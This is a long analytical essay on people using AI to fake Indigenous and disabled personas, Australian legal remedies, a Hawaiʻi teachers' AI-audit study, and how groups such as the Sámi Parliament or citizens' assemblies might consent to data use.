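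The videos were labelled inconsistently. Worrell found AI watermarks or captions on some of them, and the page descriptions mentioned AI-generated visuals, but few people read a page description before watching a clip. Guenzler found no AI label on the Facebook and Instagram videos. He also confirmed that the pages used filters to delete comments identifying the videos as AI-generated, which suggests that whoever ran them did not want to inform viewers.

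Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it may require a label on photorealistic AI-generated video and may penalise people who leave it off. There is no public sign that it penalised Mason. The accounts were still running in February 2026, when the Herald reported that he was charging subscribers $3.49 a month. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's monitor lists the case as an AI incident in *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation* (OECD, 2026), but AI wrote the entry and it does not represent the organisation's official view. In March an Australian parliamentary committee took up a wider *Inquiry into racism, hate and violence* against Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people (Parliament of Australia, 2026). No lawsuit or formal complaint over Bush Legend seems to have become public.

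### Adobe Stock and cultural flattening

A similar dispute had arisen in March 2025, when the National Indigenous Times found AI-generated pictures labelled "Indigenous Australians" on Adobe Stock, a site that sells images to publishers and advertisers. Some of the people in them had meaningless body markings. Okely, of the Arts Law Centre of Australia, explains in *The problem with AI generated images* that real markings belong to particular language groups, which have strict rules about who may use them. The site also offered AI-generated "Aboriginal artwork", and some descriptions used outdated racist terms. Adobe replied that the pictures express their contributors' "creative vision" and that nobody should take them as fact. This defence is reasonable for fantasy art but weaker here, because an advertiser who searches for Indigenous Australians presumably wants pictures of real Indigenous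 people.

*How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism*, by Stasiuk and McMullan of Murdoch University, explains why image generators misrepresent Indigenous Australians. The generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each tied to a place and a people, but captions often don't say which people a painting or garment comes from. The model therefore learns one general look for all of them, which Stasiuk and McMullan call cultural flattening. An early version of the generator Midjourney produced what appeared to be African tribespeople when asked for Indigenous Australians, and another generator gave an elderly First Nations man a Papuan headdress.

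Better captions would correct the headdress, but the Aboriginal legal academic Emma Garlett makes a more basic objection in *AI revolution poses great risk to First Nations creative work*. She writes that there are so many different Aboriginal peoples that no stock image of "an Aboriginal person" can be accurate. She is right about a picture offered as typical. Her objection is less persuasive against a picture of someone from a particular place, and it applies equally to a photograph of a real Aboriginal model sold under the same vague label.

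### Fake influencers with Down syndrome

CBS News' *Why people are using AI to fake disabilities like Down syndrome online* identified more than 30 accounts on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok that impersonated people with Down syndrome. Only a few disclosed that they used AI. One had more than 130,000 followers and promoted an adults-only site. Its owner told CBS, "I make good money from it." Another claimed to be raising funds for the National Down Syndrome Society, which had never heard of the account's supposed owner. Alex Bolden, who has Down syndrome and works for the Society, had spent years building an audience of 24,000.

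A later wave of videos shows invented craftspeople with Down syndrome who beg viewers to save their businesses. AFP's *AI-generated videos use Down syndrome to make sales* (2026) found that some of the pottery came from real creators' videos and that one "handmade" crochet bag design may be for sale on Shein, a mass-market shopping site. Nathan Rowe of Down Syndrome International said the fakes also harm real makers with Down syndrome, because buyers may conclude that anything they make "must be AI".

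In this case, the platforms removed or banned every account that CBS showed them, and Meta took down many sexualised videos after Down Syndrome International complained. Many other accounts remain, and a banned operator can quickly open a new one. Because their rules against deception and spam cover much of this conduct, the platforms did not have to decide whether people with Down syndrome have a right to control how others depict them.

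### Why control over data does not settle these cases

Worrell's objection would be just as strong if a company trained an image generator entirely on photographs of Aboriginal people who had agreed to it and been fairly paid, and a man in New Zealand then used it to make Jarren. If Aboriginal people withdrew every photograph of themselves from the company's data, Mason could switch to another company's generator or run an open-weight model on his own computer. Even a model trained on no photographs of Aboriginal people could combine a dark-skinned man, a red desert and some white paint, much as early Midjourney seems to have drawn on pictures of Africans.

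Better data can make impersonation easier. Disability organisations are supplying photographs to improve image generators, which should make pictures of their members more accurate but would also make a fake member more convincing.

In some of the Down syndrome cases, the person with a claim over the data does not belong to the group. 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* describes a network of Instagram accounts that took videos from human creators and altered their faces to make them appear to have the condition. A creator whose video was stolen can demand its removal. If she licenses the footage or accepts a payment, her complaint is resolved, but people with Down syndrome are no better off.

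### Who could sue in Australia

No Australian law gives Aboriginal people as a whole a right to approve how others depict them, but several laws cover part of the harm such depictions can cause.

| Law | Who could use it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The artist, or whoever owns the copyright | Copying a recent artwork or recording |
| Moral rights | The artist | Missing or false credit, or treatment that damages the artist's reputation |
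| Consumer law | A misled customer, a competitor or the regulator | Misleading conduct in business |
| Racial Discrimination Act | An affected person, or a representative of an affected group | Public insult or intimidation because of race |

Copyright would help a painter if an AI generator reproduced their work in recognisable form, but it expires 70 years after the author's death, so it does not cover centuries-old designs. Okely adds that an AI image made without enough human effort probably has no copyright itself, so any traditional material in it is unprotected too. Moral rights have the same limit as copyright because they belong to the author of a particular work. Okely suggests that training on an artist's work without consent might infringe their moral rights, but this would be difficult to argue where the output resembles no single painting. Guenzler describes Jarren's body paint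 as random. If so, no artist can claim the design and sue Mason on these grounds, even though its carelessness is what makes it offensive.

Mason is also not known to have used a real person's face. Some American states let people control the commercial use of their likeness, but Australia recognises no such publicity right, as the law firm Mallesons notes. Australia's online safety regulator defines a deepfake as a false depiction of "a real person", according to OpenLegal's *Deepfakes and Australian Law* (2026). That definition excludes a wholly invented man but may cover a video that puts a false face on a real woman. Defamation law also requires someone viewers can identify.

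Consumer law is more promising because it doesn't depend on owning anything. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) concluded that the law is broadly able to adapt to AI. A subscriber who paid to support a real Aboriginal naturalist could argue that Mason misled them, but the page description mentioned AI, and the subscriber would have lost only a few dollars. An Aboriginal presenter who competes for the same audience has more at stake but would find it hard to prove lost income. In other cases, the maker may be overseas, which the Law Council of Australia's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* raises as an issue in getting a remedy. A clear label would also defeat the claim, because subscribers would no longer be deceived.

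The Racial Discrimination Act comes closest to dealing with injury to a group. Section 18C makes it unlawful to do something in public that is reasonably likely to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate a person or group, if it is done because of their race. Section 18D exempts some expression, including artistic work and discussion in the public interest, if it is reasonable and in good faith. Mason would probably say he made the videos because of the animals. A complainant could answer that he chose an Aboriginal man to present them, but would then have to show that this choice was likely to insult people and not merely annoy them. It is hard to predict how a court would decide.

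Anyone who wanted to find out would first have to complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to broker an agreement but cannot rule on whether anyone broke the law. If that fails, the complainant may go to a federal court, which can order compensation. The Commission's *AHRC Submission to Racism against First Peoples inquiry* counts 40 representative complaints for First Peoples under the Act between 2017 and 2025, nine of them about racial hatred. One was about media outlets' online articles on how a group of Indigenous people had spent their damages, so the process can deal with depiction. The Commission cannot start a court case itself, and the complainant must name whoever is responsible, which is possible with Mason but may not be with an anonymous seller of crochet bags.

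A win under section 18C would establish that a video was unlawfully insulting, but not that Mason had needed permission. Australian discrimination law does not require a community's consent even for some government measures aimed at that community. The High Court held in *Maloney* that "special measures", which treat a racial group differently to promote equality, need neither consultation nor informed consent.

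### The promised law on Indigenous cultural property

The Australian government has promised a separate law on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP), the Australian term for Indigenous peoples' rights in their heritage, knowledge and art. The law would address rights that copyright mostly leaves out. The Law Council of Australia's *A new legislative framework* (2024) stresses that these rights belong to a group and pass between generations. The government set aside $13.4 million over four years and met with communities from March to June 2024. One question, listed in the Office for the Arts' *Scope of the legislation*, was whether people wanted the law to protect "artificial intelligence and emerging technologies".

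Australia's planned law to protect Indigenous cultural and intellectual property has progressed slowly. *Empowering Indigenous Knowledge and advancing IP systems*, from IP Australia, the agency responsible for patents and trade marks, says the plan is to address fake art, merchandise and souvenirs first and wider cultural rights later. Chambers and Partners' *New standalone legislation for protection of Indigenous cultural and intellectual property* noted that in 2024 the government had not settled the rules on consent, communal ownership or enforcement. The Office for the Arts' *Protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property* describes the government as still "exploring legislative options". In a 2026 submission, IP Australia called the law "a complex and long-term project" and suggested an interim strategy. One idea was a database, managed by communities under their own protocols,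 where outsiders could find out who owns a piece of knowledge and ask them.

Even a strong ICIP law might not cover Bush Legend. Such a law could let a clan stop an AI company from selling the clan's designs on T-shirts, because those designs have identifiable owners. But Bush Legend's character, Jarren, wears paint that seems to belong to no clan and recites publicly available facts about crocodiles. To prevent this kind of depiction, the law would have to protect Aboriginal identity itself against imitation, which is a much broader right than ownership of a design or story.

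### Auditing AI with teachers in Hawaiʻi

A community can check a depiction and publicly dispute it instead of trying to forbid it. A team from Stanford and other institutions asked public school teachers in Hawaiʻi what tools they would want for this (*Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026). The state requires its schools to include Hawaiian language and culture. Of the 22 teachers who took part, 15 already used AI in their teaching, and about 40% of the 22 used it for tasks involving Hawaiian culture.

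The team ran four one-hour workshops in March 2025 at two elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which has a Hawaiian-language immersion programme. The teachers described their experience with AI and then discussed real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. These included a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a simulated Captain Cook describing his time in Hawaiʻi as a feat of navigation, and pictures of a modern classroom and an *ʻohe kāpala*, a bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Teachers in the first two workshops then spent eight to ten minutes sketching as many ideas for auditing tools as they could. Those in the other two worked in small groups to draw a storyboard of a teacher using one of the ideas.

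Many of the faults they reported were factual errors. For example, ChatGPT had mixed up two traditional stories about Māui, one about finding the islands and one about the sun. Other faults were matters of emphasis, such as histories told from the US government's side, or a "modern" classroom that looked like the 1980s. Some teachers complained that the pictures showed only Polynesian children, although one teacher estimated that about 30% of the school's pupils were white. A rule giving Native Hawaiians the most prominent place in every picture would have made this problem worse.

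The teachers also disagreed about what was offensive. Most objected to the pineapples because of plantations' role in colonising Hawaiʻi, but some in the second workshop saw no bias. Teachers in that workshop had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, so they could not have noticed that the picture was wrong. Many teachers in Hawaiʻi have recently moved from the mainland, and teaching there does not by itself qualify someone to audit depictions of Hawaiian culture.

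They suggested three kinds of tool. The first would trace sources in more detail than an ordinary citation does. Hawaiian stories and proverbs vary with the person who tells them, so teachers wanted to know who had written a source and who that person's own teacher had been. The second would show which perspectives an answer included and left out. The third would let teachers and pupils flag an answer and say what was wrong with it.

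Zhao and colleagues designed a browser extension that combines these, but have not built it. A teacher who doubts an answer from ChatGPT could look up related sources and their authors' lineage, then flag the answer and explain the problem. The report would go into a database that the community hosts itself, so that outsiders could not use it to train AI. A less confident teacher could search earlier reports or pass the question to someone with more cultural knowledge. Tracing an answer to the texts that produced it is an unsolved technical problem, so the tool might only find sources on the same subject. It also could not list every missing perspective, and users would have to say which ones they were looking for.

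Teachers disagreed on who should run it. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. The study was also small, with volunteers from elementary schools on one island, and it did not include pupils or cultural practitioners. The three researchers who analysed the transcripts were all cultural outsiders, although two of the paper's nine authors are Native Hawaiian. The findings are best read as a list of what a useful tool would have to handle, and there is no evidence yet that such a tool would work.

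### A right to contest

An audit of this kind in effect gives people a right to contest a depiction but not to forbid it. Teachers who object to the pineapple puzzle can explain why and keep it out of their own lessons, while those who see no harm in it can keep using it. Nobody has to decide first who speaks for all Hawaiians. A historian the teachers criticise can still publish, and readers can consider both accounts.

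The developer may ignore every report from an audit. If it does use the reports to improve its product, the community has tested that product without pay. Zhao and colleagues recognise both problems, and add that an audit may properly end in a decision not to use AI at all. The teachers rarely talked about changing ChatGPT for everyone. They mostly wanted to know whether a particular lesson plan was good enough for their class, and a school can act on that without the developer's cooperation.

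Viewers tried to contest the depiction in Bush Legend, but Mason's filters removed their comments. A right to contest would be more useful if platforms had to display corrections that account owners could not delete, and to answer complaints from affected groups within a fixed time, with reasons. Down Syndrome International's complaint to Meta got results without any such rule, but a less well-known organisation might not get a reply. These duties would still leave Jarren online. Worrell would probably find that inadequate, but whether she should have the power to demand his removal depends on what else that power could be used to remove.

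### What a general veto would catch

A general veto would let a body acting for a group forbid any depiction it had not approved. It would have stopped Bush Legend, but it would also cover a history of ancient migration that contradicts a people's account of its origins, an investigation of a tribal council's spending, and a comedian's impression of a bishop. Limiting the veto to AI would not help much, because historians, reporters and comedians use AI too. A student who asked a chatbot about the council's finances would get no answer until the council approved one.

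Dissenting members of a community may have the most to lose from community control over depiction. Before Australia's 2023 referendum on an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice to Parliament, the NITV journalist John Paul Janke claimed that some people were using AI-generated Indigenous characters to support the No campaign. According to B&T's *ABC Issues Clarification On Claim No Campaign Used AI-Generated Indigenous People*, the ABC then clarified that he had not been accusing Warren Mundine or Jacinta Nampijinpa Price, both real Indigenous people who campaigned for No. An invented Indigenous voter would deceive the public about what Indigenous people think, whereas Mundine and Price were expressing their own views. A body that supported the Voice and held a veto over Indigenous depiction could have been tempted to treat real opponents like invented ones.

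A community can put pressure on its members without a formal veto. 2GB's *Indigenous leader silenced over welfare comments* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Indigenous leader Roy Ah-See claimed he was being silenced after an instruction to take down a social media post. Whatever the merits of his complaint, a legal power over depiction would give such instructions more force. The Hawaiʻi teachers had a historical example in old newspapers, written entirely in Hawaiian, that called surfing bad. One teacher wondered what on earth she was reading. A model that left those papers out would give a more agreeable but false picture of Hawaiian opinion.

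The lawyer Boe (2025), in *‘Hate crimes’ and 18C of the Racial Discrimination Act*, raises the concern that laws against racial insult may unduly burden First Nations people, a group they are meant to protect.

Supporters of a veto can fairly reply that people often use free speech as an excuse. One submission to the parliamentary inquiry, quoted in Te Ao Māori News' *This moment demands courage* (2026), complains that people who find it funny to vilify Aboriginal people respond to any challenge by claiming a right to free speech and telling the writer to get "a thicker skin". A right to say something does not make it decent, or oblige Meta to promote it or an AI company to generate it. A company may decline to make fake Aboriginal presenters simply because Aboriginal people have asked it not to. The objection to a veto is only that no body should be able to force everyone to stop.

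### Narrower claims

The strongest argument for restricting AI depictions applies to impersonation. If someone uses AI to pretend to be a real person, or presents an invented member of a group as real, the audience is deceived about who is speaking. A ban on this would not affect historians, critics or dissenting members, who don't need to fake an identity. It also wouldn't require an authority to speak for the group, because anyone can check whether Jarren exists. But it would allow an openly fictional Jarren, just as the law allows a novelist to invent an Aboriginal character. Kandi Pickard, who heads the National Down Syndrome Society, would go further. She told CBS that nobody without Down syndrome should speak about what it is like to have it. There are good reasons to follow this principle when choosing whom to listen to, but as a rule it would stop a mother from writing about the experience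 of her son with Down syndrome who cannot speak.

Images that resemble the dead also justify a specific restriction. Corey Tutt, the Kamilaroi founder of the science education charity Deadly Science, told NITV that AI images recreating the likeness of dead people troubled him. In many Aboriginal communities, custom restricts showing pictures of the dead, and Australian broadcasters commonly warn viewers before showing them. A family could have the right, perhaps for a limited number of years, to stop someone from making a dead relative say new things. This right would not cover old photographs or honest biographies. Accidental resemblance is harder to handle, because a generator that produces thousands of faces will sometimes produce one that a family recognises, and its user would have no way to know. It would be fair to require removal once the family complains, but not to punish the user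 for the first posting.

Custodians have a stronger claim over secret material than over material that is sacred but widely known. If someone leaks a restricted ceremony, its custodians have a claim much like that of anyone whose confidence has been betrayed, and a model that reproduces the ceremony makes the breach worse. AFP's *Experts rubbish Aboriginal 'Wandjina art' image that bears AI signs* (2025) reports that in August 2025 archaeologists and Indigenous art experts rejected a supposed rock painting of the Wandjina, a rainmaker spirit of Western Australia, that showed signs of AI. They could expose the fake because people already knew what real Wandjina paintings look like. Exposure seems a better remedy there than forbidding all unapproved images of the spirit, which would also restrict art history and religious argument. Protecting secret material is also difficult in practice, because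 a developer cannot block something it has never seen and custodians will not want to send it a list of their secrets. They would reveal less if the developer had to consult a contact in doubtful cases, an arrangement like the database IP Australia suggests.

Commercial use is too broad a ground on its own, because newspapers, films and most books are commercial. It works better when combined with deception. Selling factory-made bags as the work of a craftswoman with Down syndrome is fraud, and so is selling a machine's picture as a painting by an Aboriginal artist. Worrell proposes instead that the money from AI Blakface should go to the communities whose culture it takes. That could work for a design with known owners, but Jarren has no surname, family or nation, so there is no obvious community to receive Mason's subscription money.

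## Who may consent for a group, from the Sámi Parliament to citizens' assemblies

A developer or researcher who wants a group's permission has to know whom to ask. Researchers who plan to study Sámi health in Norway apply to a committee that the elected Sámi Parliament set up. Autistic people in Britain have no parliament, and scientists who hoped to collect DNA from 10,000 of them went ahead after consulting about a dozen. A recent proposal would fill such gaps with assemblies of people chosen by lot. Of these three cases, only the proposal was designed with generative AI in mind, but anyone who consents to an AI developer's request on a whole group's behalf will have to explain, as these bodies do, why their answer should count for everyone else.

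### The Sámi committee for health research

The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and north-western Russia. In Norway they elect the 39 members of their own parliament, Sametinget, every four years. Stordahl et al. (2015) report that any Sámi over 18 may join the electoral roll, and that the Parliament decided unanimously in 1997 that Sámi research needed ethical guidelines. It had good reason, since Norwegian scientists had once measured Sámi skulls and collected skeletons to sort people into races. Work on guidelines for health research began only in 2015, as UiT's *Ethical Guidelines for Health Research in the Sami Population* recounts, and the Parliament adopted them in 2019.

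Sametinget's guidelines, *Etiske retningslinjer for samisk helseforskning*, cover any project whose questions concern the Sámi as a group, or an area where Sámi make up a considerable share of the population. Such a project needs collective Sámi consent before it starts, and a new health register or biobank from a survey of this kind needs it too. Each later study that uses the data needs its own collective consent, even if donors have signed a broad consent form. A similar rule would have covered the migration research on Havasupai blood.

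The committee's application guide, Etisk komité for samisk helseforskning's *Søknadsveileder* (2021), explains how to apply for consent. The project leader, who normally needs a doctorate, writes a public summary in everyday language. The leader also explains, in up to 250 words each, how Sámi communities will benefit, how the team knows enough about Sámi life to avoid stereotypes, and how Sámi partners will be able to change the project. Partners must represent the people the research is meant to help. They might come from a patients' organisation or the Parliament's council of elders, but a Sámi researcher on the team doesn't count. Applicants can expect a decision within two weeks of the committee's meeting, and must apply again to make substantial changes to the project. Bachelor's and master's students don't need partners, and consent isn't required for projects that began before the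 committee was formed on 12 August 2020.

*Etiske retningslinjer for samisk helseforskning*, a presentation by the committee's chair and secretary, Kvernmo and Eliassen, lists seven members, including a judge, a psychologist and a member of a patients' council. The Sámi Parliaments of Sweden and Finland had each appointed one member. Between February 2021 and October 2023, the committee decided 44 applications for consent and refused 10, most of which it approved at the second attempt. In practice, then, a refusal has mostly been a request to revise and reapply. Typical reasons for refusal were that applicants had ignored the guidelines, said too little about partnership or lacked knowledge of Sámi culture. No newer count seems to be available.

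The guidelines are not a statute, but the committee bases its authority on two UN human rights covenants, which take precedence over other Norwegian laws, and on researchers' legal duty of care. Its practical power comes from the approval that Norwegian law requires for most health research. Regional medical ethics committees grant this approval only with the Sámi committee's prior consent, according to *Topic*, the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' overview of research on Indigenous peoples and minorities. Even researchers who think the Sámi Parliament shouldn't decide such things can't start without its committee's agreement. First Nations in Canada have mostly had to negotiate a comparable power contract by contract.

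That power may soon shrink. Norway's national parliament amended the Health Research Act in 2025, and NEM og REK (2026), the national and regional medical ethics committees, explain that studies using only registers will no longer need regional approval. Researchers will send their protocol to a public database, and no ethics committee will review it. The Sámi guidelines will still require collective consent for a register study about the Sámi, but the regional committee will presumably no longer be able to insist on it. In its annual report for 2025, Sametinget (2026) says the government's proposals did not discuss Sámi health research, so it assumed they did not affect the committee's mandate. That assumption could be optimistic, since a team that trains a diagnostic model on register data alone may well qualify for the exemption.

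The Norwegian committee deals only with health. Finland's Sámi Parliament has gone further. Its elected council decides on collective consent for research "and other activities" affecting Sámi culture and traditional knowledge, according to the Parliament's *Research Ethics Council of the Sámi Parliament*. That wording appears to cover training a chatbot on Sámi stories. But the council's remit comes from the Parliament's own rules of procedure, whose current version expires at the end of 2027, and it is hard to see what a foreign company would lose by not applying for consent.

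An election doesn't make everyone feel represented. Sametinget, the Sámi Parliament, reports high turnout in 2025 but acknowledges that some people do not feel seen or heard in it, and it is setting up committees to look into this. Sámi who never joined the electoral roll cannot vote, but the health committee decides for them too. Voters who find the committee too strict or too lenient can still elect people who will change it.

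### Spectrum 10K

The people who stopped the Spectrum 10K study were unelected. The Autism Research Centre at the University of Cambridge launched the study on 24 August 2021 with £3 million from Wellcome, a medical research charity. The centre planned to collect DNA and health information from 10,000 autistic people and their families, to study autism and conditions that often accompany it, such as epilepsy. Ethics committees in England and Scotland had approved the study, and the team had discussed its design with a dozen autistic people and family members. In the Autism Research Centre's *What the Spectrum 10K Consultation Taught Us*, Simon Baron-Cohen, who led the study, says such consultation was standard practice at the time.

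The team paused recruitment on 10 September, less than three weeks after the launch. Scientific American's *High-Profile Autism Genetics Project Paused Amid Backlash* describes a boycott campaign led by autistic people, a petition with more than 5,000 signatures, and a request from the charity Autistica to remove its endorsement. Many objectors feared that the data would help develop a prenatal test for autism. Baron-Cohen replied that his team opposed eugenics and that such a test was impossible, because autism involves hundreds or thousands of genes and doctors diagnose it from behaviour. His reply explained his team's intentions but was less reassuring about other researchers who might later get the data.

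Objectors also complained to the Health Research Authority, which regulates such studies in England. One complaint was that children whose parents had consented for them could not have all their data removed when they reached the age of consent. The authority's *Spectrum 10K how HRA manages your feedback* (2021) records that the ethics approval stood, though the authority accepted that the original review could have considered some of the issues. The pause was therefore the researchers' own decision, but they needed the authority's permission to restart.

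An outside agency and an autistic researcher, Karen Leneh Buckle, then led a consultation together. It closed in May 2023 after hearing from more than 500 autistic people, parents and carers, according to The Transmitter (2024). Some strongly wanted the study to go ahead and others wanted it stopped. The team looked into making DNA samples optional and letting autistic people decide who could use the data, but it closed the study on 30 January 2025. In the Autism Research Centre's *Spectrum 10K* (2025), the team explains that it no longer needed new samples because other large genetic databases had become available. A campaigner who had started the hashtag against the study called the closure "an amazing feat" in Autistic Ltd's *Closing Spectrum 10K a victory for autistic advocacy* (2025). Both accounts may be partly right, since the objections caused the pause and the other databases became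 available during it.

The Health Research Authority's *Spectrum 10K* confirms that the researchers destroyed all the data and saliva samples, including backups. This withdrawal was more complete than the one the Havasupai got. But the team's next studies will use existing genetic and health registers, which require no new donors. People who feared what genetic research on autism might lead to have gained little if the same research continues on larger databases.

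It is also unclear whose refusal this was. Britain has around 700,000 autistic people, so the petition had about one signature for every 140 of them, and some signatories may not have been autistic. The consultation reached fewer than one in a thousand. Neither figure shows what most autistic people wanted, and those who had hoped to take part lost the chance even though nobody had decided on behalf of autistic people that they should. Baron-Cohen concludes that large studies need to consult far more widely. That would help researchers learn what people think, but consulting 500 people instead of twelve doesn't settle how many objections should stop a study.

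### Assemblies picked by lot

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose a "consent assembly" that could decide for a group. It follows the model of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents study a question and recommend an answer, as in Ireland on abortion and same-sex marriage. The proposal is speculative design, which works out how something might function by imagining it in detail. An outside expert reviewed the scenarios, but nobody has run a consent assembly.

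A company or regulator would start the process with a written request explaining what it wants to do with people's data and why. A neutral organisation, perhaps the national data protection authority, would then run the rest of the process.

1. **Selection.** Citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. A lottery among those who volunteer picks between 30 and 200 members, balanced by characteristics such as age, gender and income. A consent assembly might also balance people's attitudes to privacy. Anyone with a professional or personal interest in the matter is excluded.
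2. **Learning.** Members hear from the company and from independent lawyers and engineers, and question them. This may take a day or several months.
3. **Deliberation.** Members argue the matter out in small groups and full sessions, with a neutral facilitator. They consider a purpose, such as training image generators, before turning to particular kinds of company.
4. **Decision.** The assembly accepts, accepts on conditions or refuses. It passes on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support. A new assembly meets if the technology or the law changes.

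In one of the scenarios, a start-up that wants to train a generative AI model offers several online platforms money for pictures their users have uploaded. The users agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before such models existed. The platforms can't trace everybody concerned, because some users have deleted their accounts and many pictures show people who never had one. The assembly therefore includes people who used the platforms and people who did not, and women and racialised people also meet in an assembly of their own. The answer is no, because the original consent did not cover this use.

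The reasoning is sensible, but Kyi and colleagues invented the ending, and another writer could have had the same assembly accept in return for a share of the money. They also cite research on real citizens' assemblies, in which 90% of proposed policies had the support of more than 70% of members. This probably overstates how often strangers would agree about a contested use of their photographs, because proposals usually reach a final vote only after a good deal of discussion.

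The proposal doesn't say what happens when an assembly falls short of the 75% needed to make a recommendation. An assembly of 50 needs 38 votes, so if 30 members want to accept and 20 want to refuse, it recommends neither. Developers now usually train on whatever data they can get, so under that default a split assembly would change nothing. If no recommendation counted as refusal, 13 members could block any project. The choice of default may matter more than the careful selection of members.

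Kyi and colleagues want individuals to be able to opt out of an assembly's decision. This would work for website cookies but is harder to apply in their own image scenario, where an assembly is held because the platforms cannot trace the people in the pictures. For example, a woman in the background of a stranger's holiday photograph can hardly opt out if neither she nor the platform knows the photograph is there.

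### A small group in a random sample

Kyi and colleagues list proportional representation of all subgroups among the advantages of random selection. It is true on average, over many assemblies. Any single assembly can easily miss a small group. If a subgroup makes up 3% of the population, each randomly selected member has a 97% chance of not belonging to it, and the chance that none of 50 members belongs to it is

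0.97^50 ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

| Members in the assembly | Chance that nobody from the subgroup is there |
|---|---|
| 30 | 40% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.2% |

Even in the assembly of 50, the chance of having at most one member from the subgroup is 56%, and one person may not want to speak for the rest of the subgroup. That chance would be higher if people from the subgroup were less likely to accept the invitation.

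Organisers can reserve seats for subgroups if they know in advance which ones the decision will affect. This ensures that those subgroups are present, but their members can still lose every vote, since two people out of 50 fall well short of the 13 needed to block a recommendation. They may persuade the rest, which is the point of deliberating, but that is a lot to ask of two people whose neighbours have never had to think about the problem.

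A separate assembly lets a subgroup make its own decision. The one in the image scenario, for women and racialised people, would represent more than half the population of most countries, so a small minority could be overlooked in it just as easily. It is also unclear what a platform should do if the two assemblies disagreed about a photograph of many different people. The Sámi Parliament avoids some of these problems because only Sámi vote for it, and they were a people with shared institutions before anyone asked for their data. But speakers of North Sámi could still outvote speakers of the smaller Sámi languages.

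### Whether a group can consent at all

Some people would call group consent a figure of speech, since only a person can consent and a people has no mind. On this view, what the Norwegian system calls Sámi consent is a decision by a few committee members, and the only real question is what gives them authority over other Sámi.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group with a settled way of making decisions can take a position that is not just the sum of its members' opinions. Suppose a council of three will allow a speech recognition project only if it benefits the community and keeps the recordings safe.

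| | Does it benefit the community? | Are the recordings safe? | Allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the council votes on the project, it refuses by two to one. If it votes on each condition and follows the results, it consents, even though two of its three members think it should refuse. List and Pettit see cases like this as a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right. A sceptic could reply that these cases only show how much power belongs to whoever sets the agenda.

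I don't think anyone who designs a consent process has to settle this, because on either view a group needs a procedure that its members have reason to accept. Autistic people as a whole have no such procedure. The Spectrum 10K team could have learned a great deal by surveying all 700,000 of them, but without a rule for turning the answers into a decision, it still would not have had their collective consent. A consent assembly has a procedure, but the population never chose it. An elected legislature could partly fix that by authorizing the assembly in law.

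The bioethicist Eric Juengst made a more practical objection in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998). The populations that geneticists study rarely coincide with communities that have leaders, and one community's consent can expose a much larger population that nobody consulted. The Norwegian committee consents to projects in Norway, but a finding about Sámi genes also concerns Sámi in Sweden and Finland. Giving each of those countries' parliaments a seat on the committee reduces this problem, though their members can be outvoted.

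### Two permissions

The Sámi guidelines state that collective consent is in addition to individual consent and does not affect anyone's right to take part or decline. A researcher therefore needs both permissions. The committee can stop a study, and a patient can still decline to join one it has approved.

This arrangement limits the damage that an unrepresentative body can do. A bad Sámi committee could block useful research, but it could not hand over blood samples from anyone who objected. A consent assembly that sets a default for everyone is much more dangerous, because its consent replaces millions of individual decisions. Kyi and colleagues admit that this erodes individual choice and may not be specific enough for European data protection law. They mention an alternative, closer to the Sámi rule, in which assemblies recommend options that individuals could accept or change. This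 would be slower, would yield less data, and would not solve the problem of people whom nobody can find.

Requiring permission from both the individual and the committee has a drawback that the guidelines understate. People can still decline to take part, but they can't join a project the committee has refused. A Sámi patient with a rare disease might care far more about the research than about the Parliament's reasons for rejecting it.

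### Protection from outsiders and pressure on members

*Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), by the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka, offers a way to judge such powers. Kymlicka calls a group's claims against the wider society *external protections* and its claims against its own members *internal restrictions*. He thinks liberals should support external protections that put groups on a more equal footing and generally reject restrictions on members' basic freedoms. A committee that turns away a university is exercising an external protection, but it would be imposing an internal restriction if it forbade a Sámi woman to write about her own illness.

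One decision can both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members, as it would for the patient with the rare disease. Kymlicka's distinction between the two still helps us see whom a rule binds and what it takes from them. Losing the chance to join one study is a real loss, but a much smaller one than losing the right to speak.

Susan Moller Okin thought this test was too lenient. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) she argued that groups often restrict women at home, where no formal rule is visible, and that group rights tend to strengthen the older men who usually negotiate them. She wanted women, especially younger women, to participate fully in negotiating such rights. Her argument also applies to gay members of a religious minority or disabled members of a tribe, who may most need protection from the people who consent on their behalf.

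A study of domestic violence would be a good test, because leaders might call it stigmatising while the women it concerned might badly want it done. The Sámi guidelines forbid stereotyped portrayals, which a nervous committee could use as an excuse to refuse the study. But they also require partners from the group the research is meant to benefit, so a team studying violence against Sámi women would have to work with Sámi women, even if prominent men objected. The reasons Kvernmo and Eliassen give for past refusals concern how researchers prepared, not whether the findings might be unwelcome. A committee could guard further against unjustified refusals by publishing its reasons and allowing an appeal to people who had no part in the first decision.

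### What a dissenting member may share

Once a community has refused, a member who disagrees should be free to say so and to criticise whoever decided. The member should also be free to share their own medical history, voice, photographs and memories, even though these reveal something about other people, as almost any memoir does. DNA is a harder case, because it discloses facts about relatives who may object. Asking them would be considerate, but giving every cousin a veto over a DNA test would severely restrict the member.

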